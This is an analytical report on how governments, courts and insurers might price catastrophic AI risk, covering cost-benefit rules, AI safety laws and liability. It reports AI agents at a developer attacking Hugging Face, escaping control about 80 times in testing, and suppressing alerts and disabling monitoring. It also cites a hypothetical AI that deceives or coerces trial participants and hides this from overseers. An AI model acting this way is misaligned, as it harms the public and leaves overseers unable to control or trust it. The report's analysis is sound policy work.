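### Federal guidance and the habit of rounding down

Agencies sometimes leave very unlikely disasters out of their analyses. Phillips-Robins reports that some ignore risks below an arbitrary probability and that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. In 2022 he found no public regulatory analysis that tried to calculate the benefits of preventing pandemics, bioterrorist attacks or harm from hostile AI.

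Rounding a small probability down to zero can hide a large expected loss. A one-in-100,000 annual chance of an event that killed all 340 million Americans would mean 3,400 expected deaths a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, preventing those deaths would be worth $34 billion a year. An agency that ignored any annual risk below one in 10,000 would put that benefit at zero.

The main federal guidance on these calculations is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. Phillips-Robins wanted OMB to add instructions on catastrophic risks. He also proposed that each relevant agency send the White House an annual plan listing the extreme risks in its field, experts' estimates of how likely each one is, and ways to reduce them.

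OMB did revise the circular, publishing a draft in April 2023 and a final version that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, examines the two versions section by section. Less than 15 months after the final version came out, President Trump instructed OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, in a January 2025 executive order titled *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). Graham and Noe (2026), two former White House regulatory officials, expect some of the Biden administration's changes to return in modified form.

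Several features of the 2003 text matter for AI:

- It uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 version used 2%.
- It concentrates on benefits to people in the United States and asks agencies to report effects abroad separately, according to Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the main total for a rule that prevented a global catastrophe might include only 4% of the lives saved.
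- It requires a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with an economic impact of more than $1 billion, as an OMB memo explains. A rule that seriously slowed a frontier developer could easily exceed that threshold.

Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still considers the 2003 guidance useful. He suggests that agencies could give a range for foreign benefits, because research indicates that Americans are willing to pay to help people abroad, though less than to help one another.

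In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of some air-pollution rules because it thought the figures suggested too much certainty. It would still report the reduction in emissions. If the EPA considers these estimates too uncertain despite decades of research on air pollution, an estimate of the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe would have little chance of being accepted.

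Transportation Department officials can omit a cost-benefit analysis if they explain why the need for safety makes one unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026). But they must also identify ten existing burdens to remove for every significant new regulation, following a general policy in Trump's 2025 order. Supporters of a new safety rule may therefore have to find ten burdens to remove even if the rule's benefits clearly exceed its costs.

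### The dismal theorem

A more theoretical objection is that cost-benefit analysis might fail completely when the worst outcomes are bad enough. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change and called it the dismal theorem. The theorem combines uncertainty about how likely extreme outcomes are with the idea that money matters more to people as they become poorer.

Someone who has measured only three men can't tell how much height varies, so they have to take the possibility of a nine-foot man more seriously than someone who has measured thousands. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this kind of uncertainty produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme. Nobody knows the shape of the tail for climate change, so a 5%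 chance of more than five degrees of warming could come with almost no chance of exceeding six degrees, or with a chance of over 1% of exceeding ten, as Phillips-Robins notes.

The table shows why rare disasters matter. It uses an assumed value of 2 for aversion to uneven consumption in the Ramsey rule, which makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable when people's income falls to a tenth of its present level. Each outcome's weight in the analysis is its probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome.

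| Income falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, thin tail | Weight, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Weight, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| A thousandth | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| A ten-thousandth | 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

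With the thin tail, the worst outcomes hardly affect the total, which never exceeds about 0.11. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The calculation then implies that society should give up almost all its present income to have slightly more in the worst future, which doesn't help a regulator decide on any particular rule.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only in special conditions. He explains that an expected loss can be infinite only if there is both a fat tail and no limit to how much society can lose. Most disasters do have such a limit. Even extinction is a finite loss if people place a finite value on their lives, as they appear to when they accept small risks of death in exchange for money or convenience.

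Putting a limit on the loss makes the answer finite but somewhat arbitrary. If the analyst stops the fat-tailed example at a thousandth of present income, the weights add up to about 11. Adding one more row raises the total to 111. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about extinction. He cites a "minimum estimate" of its cost, $600 trillion, by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each would give $80 quadrillion, more than 130 times as much.

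Weitzman told Nordhaus that his own choice of mathematics was somewhat arbitrary and that other versions had roughly similar implications. Weitzman (2011) again put more weight on the basic ideas than on the technical details. In a passage quoted by the blog The Old Canard (2014), Nordhaus acknowledged that the data often "speak softly or not at all" about extreme events.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinite expected loss depends on unrealistic assumptions, but the most extreme outcomes can still dominate a finite total. No data show whether losses from AI have a fat tail, so an agency could make almost any AI rule pass or fail a cost-benefit test by changing the worst outcome it includes.

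### Jones's estimate of what AI safety is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids an infinite loss by treating extinction as the death of everyone alive today and valuing those deaths as agencies value others. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years, each person could spread the payment over that time at 5–10% of income a year.

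This is how much people should pay to remove the risk completely, but real safety spending would remove only part of it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, therefore builds a model in which society faces a single 1% risk of extinction in ten years and can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's output on safety would remove half of that avoidable part. The best amount to spend each year, as a share of output, is approximately:

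value of removing the avoidable risk − 1 / (effectiveness × years)

In ten years, the remaining life of the average American would be worth about 120 times annual consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 60% of a year's output. The effectiveness is 0.5 and the period is ten years, so the second term is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20%. Subtracting this from 60% gives spending of 40% of output a year, but the approximation is poor for such large amounts, and the exact answer is 15.8%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

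| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.1% | 0% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 10% of the avoidable risk | 0% |
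| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending falls to zero when the risk is so small, or safety work so ineffective, that even the first dollar would not be worthwhile. It also falls slightly when safety work is very effective, because society needs less of it.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different combinations of assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, or about $2.3 trillion for the United States. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of output in 65% of them.

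Jones concludes that society is probably spending far too little to reduce the risk from advanced AI. He compares this risk with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those infected, though he accepts that the comparison is limited. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They advise governments not to rely on the value of all future generations, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

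Jones's calculation needs no unusual moral assumptions, which is its strength. Its main weakness is that he had no data on how effective safety spending is. The 8.1% average depends on the ranges he chose, so it is better evidence that large spending could be justified than that 8.1% is the right amount. According to Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give an exact figure.

The $10 million value of a life is also less reliable for large risks. It implies that each person should pay $2 million to avoid a 20% chance of extinction, which is more than most people could ever afford. Even with a correct national budget for AI safety, an agency would still have to work out which precautions to require from a particular developer.

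### Four decision rules, one model

Suppose a new AI model might be dangerous, and a regulator can allow its release now, require a year of testing first, or ban it. Testing would cost $20 billion in delayed benefits but prevent most of the damage.

| | Release now | Test first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result if the model is safe | $100 billion | $80 billion | $0 |
| Result if it is dangerous | −$1,000 billion | −$300 billion | $0 |
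| Expected value, 0.1% chance of danger | $99 billion | $80 billion | $0 |
| Expected value, 1% chance | $89 billion | $76 billion | $0 |
| Expected value, 5% chance | $45 billion | $61 billion | $0 |
| Expected value, 20% chance | −$120 billion | $4 billion | $0 |

A regulator that takes the ordinary cost-benefit approach of maximising expected value would release the model if the chance of danger were below about 2.8%, test it if the chance were between 2.8% and 21%, and ban it if the chance were higher. This approach gives a clear answer only if the regulator can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

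The precautionary principle is to act against an extreme threat even when its probability is unknown. It is a reason not to release the model now, but it doesn't settle whether testing is enough. Phillips-Robins also points out that doing without a technology can be dangerous, since the AI that might destroy humanity might instead cure its worst diseases.

Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here is a ban, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden fault. A regulator that followed maximin would reject the drug. A regulator also cannot use maximin to choose between options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. If a foreign developer might release an equally dangerous model whatever the regulator did, all three options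 could end in a $1 trillion loss.

Legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that when probabilities are truly unknown, it is just as rational to choose the option with the best possible outcome, which here means immediate release. They regard the choice between the two rules as arbitrary.

In robust decision-making, the regulator looks for an option that performs acceptably across a range of assumptions. The regulator can measure how far each option falls short of the best one at each probability. If the chance of danger could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, releasing the model could be $124 billion worse than the best option, and a ban could be $99 billion worse. Testing is never more than about $19 billion worse, so a cautious regulator would choose it.

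This seems the most useful approach when experts disagree as much as they do about AI, because the regulator needs only a range of probabilities. But the regulator still has to choose that range, and one pessimistic expert could change the decision by widening it. If the regulator considers no chance of danger above 1%, immediate release is best across the whole range. If it includes a 50% chance, testing could be $110 billion worse than a ban, and the same method favours a ban.

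### Why governments act too little or too late

Even an agency with a good decision rule depends on developers for much of its information. It can hire its own testers and demand documents, but developers may lack the information themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did when their agents attacked Hugging Face.

AI also changes faster than agencies usually write rules. The Transportation Department's procedural changes took effect in May 2026, a year after it proposed them. In a year, AI can progress enough to make an insurer's claims data outdated, and it could make a rule outdated too. Governments can act faster through direct orders, as the United States did when it halted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June. But Circular A-4 covers only formal rulemaking, so such an order can be issued without the analysis it requires.

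Voters reward politicians for benefits they notice. Phillips-Robins observes that voters do not thank a leader for spending money now to prevent a disaster in 50 years, so each leader leaves the problem to the next. A president who ignored a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year would have a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without it happening. People also tend to neglect small probabilities and events they have never experienced, which makes it easier for a leader to delay action.

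A country that slows its own AI developers bears most of the cost, but much of the safety benefit goes to people in other countries, so every government has a reason to let others act first. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that even a well-coordinated effort by one country is far from enough against a global danger such as climate change. The same may be true of AI if developers elsewhere can build equally dangerous models.

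Regulated companies also have much stronger reasons to influence a rule than the public does. If the $3 billion measure reduces Americans' expected losses by $5 billion, the average American gains about $15. The developer can afford to send lawyers and economists to argue over every clause, but hardly anyone else will spend a day studying the proposal for $15. The Transportation Department received only 18 comments on its rule, most of them supportive, though a procedural rule like this one attracts less attention than a safety rule would.

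Agencies also need the industry's technical knowledge, which gives companies another way to shape what officials consider practical. This influence can sometimes make rules stricter, because a large developer might welcome an expensive testing requirement that its smaller rivals could not afford.

### When a vague threat justifies a costly rule

Uncertainty can also lead governments to do too much. If extinction costs $600 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $600 million. Posner discusses physicists' suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a strangelet, a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The probability was tiny, but placing a high enough value on human survival could justify banning accelerators. The same reasoning would let anyone block almost any technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome.

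Excessive caution can lead to deaths. Suppose a rule delays an AI system that would have prevented 10,000 American deaths from disease. The rule could still pass a cost-benefit test if it reduced the chance that all Americans die by 0.003 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the rule's supporters and opponents could disagree about whether it had occurred with little risk of being proved wrong.

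Phillips-Robins suggests two safeguards. The first is to become more sceptical as the claimed benefits grow. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions often means the analysis has gone wrong. The second is to require a convincing explanation alongside the numbers whenever the result depends on a very small probability of an enormous loss.

The scepticism applies less to AI risk in general than to strangelets, because many specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, far above one in a million. It applies more strongly to individual rules. A rule requiring developers to isolate cybersecurity tests from the internet is clearly connected to the attack on Hugging Face. Justifying a limit on the size of all new models would take a much longer argument about which disasters it would prevent and whether developers could achieve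 the same abilities another way.

False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe officials who tell people to leave an island when there is a 5% chance of a disastrous hurricane. The advice is sensible, but on average 19 out of 20 such evacuations will prove unnecessary, and residents may start to ignore the warnings. A regulator that delayed 20 AI models, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, would face the same problem. It would also have more trouble defending itself, because people can see whether a hurricane arrives but not what a model would have done without the delay.

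## What current laws and lawsuits charge AI developers for risk

The European Union and three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but none makes a developer pay more for a more dangerous model. The laws impose fines for breaking rules, most of which concern planning, testing and disclosure. Victims can also sue under older laws, which put a price on individual injuries but leave out much of the loss from a large disaster.

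### Four safety laws

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's definitions. The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
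|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face a fine | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Frontier developers with over $500 million of annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Time to report a serious incident | No undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
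| Main enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The thousands of separate frauds behind the FBI's $21 billion figure would not count because they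 are not a single incident. The definition has no higher category for worse disasters, so a $2 billion accident and human extinction fall in the same class.

The EU's term, "systemic risk", covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss. The AI Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is a tenth of the states' threshold for a frontier model. The EU's definition therefore covers more models and more kinds of harm, but it would be harder to turn into an amount of money.

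All three states require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and regularly send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, and the main penalty clauses do not apply to them. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore train a very dangerous model without facing a fine under these clauses, even though it might be the developer least able to pay damages.

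The EU law has a different gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model, given in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

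### The largest fines and a $1 trillion harm

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules, withholds information or refuses access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The fine can reach 3% of the whole corporate group's turnover in the previous financial year, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

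Anthropic's market value on 20 November was about 40 times its past year's sales, which implies sales of $30–40 billion. OpenAI expected to reach annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025). The table treats these figures as a full year's turnover, which overstates OpenAI's turnover for 2025.

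| Developer | Annual turnover | Largest EU fine | Share of a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $100 million | €15 million | 0.002% |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $600 million | 0.06% |
| Anthropic | $30–40 billion | $0.9–1.2 billion | About 0.1% |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion | $12 billion | 1.2% |

Alphabet's limit is 20 times OpenAI's because Alphabet sells more advertising, not because its models are more dangerous.

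The state fines are far smaller. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every 15 minutes. New York legislators cut their state's limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

If a developer promises in its safety framework to take the $3 billion measure from the earlier example, then skips it to save money, it risks a $1 million fine in California. In Europe, Anthropic would risk a fine of at most about $1.2 billion, so it would still save money by breaking the promise. Alphabet would expect to lose money by breaking it only if the chance of a maximum fine were above 25%.

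New York and Illinois also make large developers pay the cost of administering the laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the responsible office's costs among these developers. A developer owes this charge even if it breaks no rule, but the total depends on the office's expenses, not on the danger to the public.

There is little enforcement to learn from so far. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only a few months ago, and California's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027.

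### Why a fine for breaking a rule is not a price

Suppose one developer follows every rule but releases a model with a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Another releases a model with a 0.01% annual chance of the same disaster but reports an incident a week late. Under California's law, the first pays nothing and the second pays up to $1 million. If each paid the expected loss from its model, the first would owe $10 billion a year and the second $100 million.

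The fines can vary a little, because the state laws link them to the severity of the violation and the Commission has to consider how serious an infringement is and how long it lasted. A court could therefore fine a developer more for hiding a dangerous test result than for missing a deadline. But nobody has to estimate the expected harm, and the caps on fines would prevent a fine from matching it.

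A rule can still reduce risk without putting a price on it. If a regulator could require the developer to take the $3 billion measure, society's expected loss would halve to $5 billion. The developer would pay for the measure but not for most of the remaining harm, so it might release a model that society would be better off without, the second of the two mistakes Shavell identified. For example, if the model were worth $4 billion to a developer with $100 billion of assets, the developer would gain $0.5 billion after paying for the measure and its own expected damages.

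SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and it imposes fines for breaking them. It does not require the $3 billion measure or any other particular precaution, so a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Publication limits this problem, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a developer that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days.

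From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and how well its internal controls work. The audit should expose broken promises, but a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

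### What victims can recover

A victim who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In a product liability case, the victim tries to prove that the product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning, and may not have to prove carelessness.

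American courts have not resolved whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the parties settled before trial.

Successful claimants can recover compensation for medical costs, lost earnings, property damage and pain. Families can recover the financial support they lose when a relative dies. Courts can add punitive damages if a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger.

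Most injury claims against developers so far concern individual deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly discussing his plans with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The estate of an 83-year-old woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions that led her son to kill her and himself, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Her son was the one using ChatGPT, so if such claims succeed, developers will have to pay for some of the harm they cause to third parties.

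Proving the cause will be harder in a large disaster, especially one that involves a criminal. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of building a working weapon without an AI model and a 15% chance with its help. If he uses the model and succeeds, the chance that it made the difference is only one in three. A court that requires victims to show that the model probably made the difference would award them nothing, although the model accounts for a third of the risk. Some courts use looser tests of causation, so victims might still receive damages.

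Negligence law also usually excludes financial losses when the person claiming them suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not claim for income they lost when residents left the area. An AI cyberattack that shut down payment systems might cause mostly losses of this kind. If such losses made up $800 billion of $1 trillion in damage, victims might be able to claim for only $200 billion, even from a developer that could pay the full amount.

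California bars AI developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Developers can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else caused the harm.

The new safety laws may also help victims indirectly. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their laws, while California's law has no express bar, according to Wilson Sonsini. But all three leave existing legal rights in place, so a victim could cite a developer's published framework as evidence of what the company knew it should do. Proposals to make developers liable for more of the harm they cause would go further than any of these laws.

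### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that this created a public nuisance, the legal term for interference with rights that the whole public shares. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards.

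Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

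Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices at issue. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation. But the total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement. In a case about surgical mesh, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications individually and ordered it to pay about $302 million.

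These penalties would depend on how often OpenAI broke the law, and the surrendered profits on how much it gained, so neither would reflect the harm it risked. A court order to isolate dangerous tests could improve safety more than these payments would, because OpenAI could not treat the order as a business expense.

The reported claims rely on older laws instead of SB 53, which may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack seems to have caused no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, which leaves only the last category. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which seems closer to the definition. SB 53 can therefore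 exclude smaller incidents that are early signs of catastrophic risk.

### The suits to stop development

Four days before California sued, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any model more capable than their current best. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* identifies the non-profits as Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that they also want to halt work on AI that improves itself without human oversight.

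The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the state. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and they use the companies' own warnings as evidence. According to Athrappully, these include Anthropic's statement to investors about the limits of the insurance industry. A warning that may protect the company from shareholder lawsuits therefore also helps others sue it.

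A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives theirs some support. The groups will have more difficulty persuading a judge that a future catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping five companies now. The judge would have to weigh the same disputed probabilities as a regulator, with less technical help.

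Florida and eight other states are seeking narrower limits. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The other eight states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

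Such an order would not let the developer pay to continue. It could therefore prevent a disaster that no company could pay for, but it could also block a model whose benefits exceeded its expected harm.

### The White House accord and federal power

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored it would pay no fine. The company might still face a claim like California's if it falsely told the public that it was following the accord.

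The federal government has also tried to limit what the states can do. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and as of mid-November 2026 Congress had not regulated AI or replaced the states' rules. That may change now that Democrats, who want to regulate AI, have won control of Congress.

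SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that until Congress acts, the three states' laws are in practice a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

### The case for rules before prices

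Legislators can require disclosure without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The Illinois House passed its safety bill by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A charge equal to the expected loss, however, depends on that probability. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would be $1.2 billion using the sceptical forecasters' 2023 estimate and $200 billion using the concerned group's. The lower charge might hardly affect a developer's decisions, while the higher one could bankrupt it.

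Regulators can also write rules about conduct in response to failures that have already happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, they can require better isolation of tests without knowing whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

Standardised reports and audits could later provide the information needed to price AI risk. California's legislators found that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent and that the government needed standardised reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a shift from trusting developers' reports to verifying them. Two California proposals, SB 813 and AB 1405, would give private regulators or auditors a formal role.

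But current laws do not give this information to the insurers and investors who would price the risk. All three states exempt incident reports and internal risk assessments from public-records laws. Insurers and investors will see only anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries may leave out many near misses because the laws define a critical incident narrowly.

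Starting with rules makes the most sense for ordinary accidents, which happen often enough that better reports can improve estimates within a few years. For the largest disasters, a legislature that waits for agreement on the odds before charging developers might not charge them until after a disaster has happened.

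## Liability rules and compulsory insurance as corrections

When a developer pays damages for an accident, courts could add the expected loss from a larger disaster that has not happened. Legislatures could also require developers to buy insurance or pay for one another's disasters. These proposals would make dangerous conduct more expensive than it is under current law, but developers and insurers could not pay out more money than they have.

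### Strict liability and negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to identify something a careful developer would have done differently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compares this to a lawsuit over a road accident. The court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to find a developer negligent just for building a powerful model. Because nobody knows how to make such models reliably safe, victims may also struggle to name a precaution that would have protected them.

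Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Suppose $200 million of research would produce a new way to detect deceptive models and cut a developer's expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million. The research would save the developer $500 million in expected damages under strict liability, but nothing under negligence if it already follows the industry's best practices, because it would probably owe nothing anyway.

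American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts consider how great the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Frontier AI development might qualify, but courts rarely recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once the company has sold it. Weil thinks courts could add AI without departing far from precedent, but he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted. Product liability may not help much either, because a victim who blames a product's design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

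Strict liability could also discourage useful models, since many of AI's benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a model would earn its developer $4 billion, give other people $3 billion of benefits and cause $5 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion from its release, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so wouldn't release it. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers leave victims with the costs. A $3 billion subsidy would solve the problem in this example, if the government could identify the right models.

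Another objection, from Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's liability policy would often duplicate that coverage, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. The public could be worse off if strict liability prevented only a few extra injuries. This objection is weaker for the largest disasters, which private insurance mostly doesn't cover.

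### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone cannot make a developer pay for harm beyond the value of its assets. Weil would have courts award punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the disaster it risked before one happens. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

Suppose a developer's conduct has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If it also has a 1 in 10 chance of first causing an accident that the developer can pay for, punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion. If the developer halved the chance of disaster and the court recognised this, the damages would fall to $5 billion. The developer would save an expected $500 million, equal to the reduction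 in expected harm to society.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each receive $100,000 in compensation. The jury also decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds the expected loss of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each harmed participant.

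This simplified version would undercharge the developer unless an accident of this kind was certain. If the chance was 1 in 10, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million. In the interview, Weil says that courts should spread the charge for the unrealised disaster across the accidents that reach them, which would mean larger awards when accidents are unlikely.

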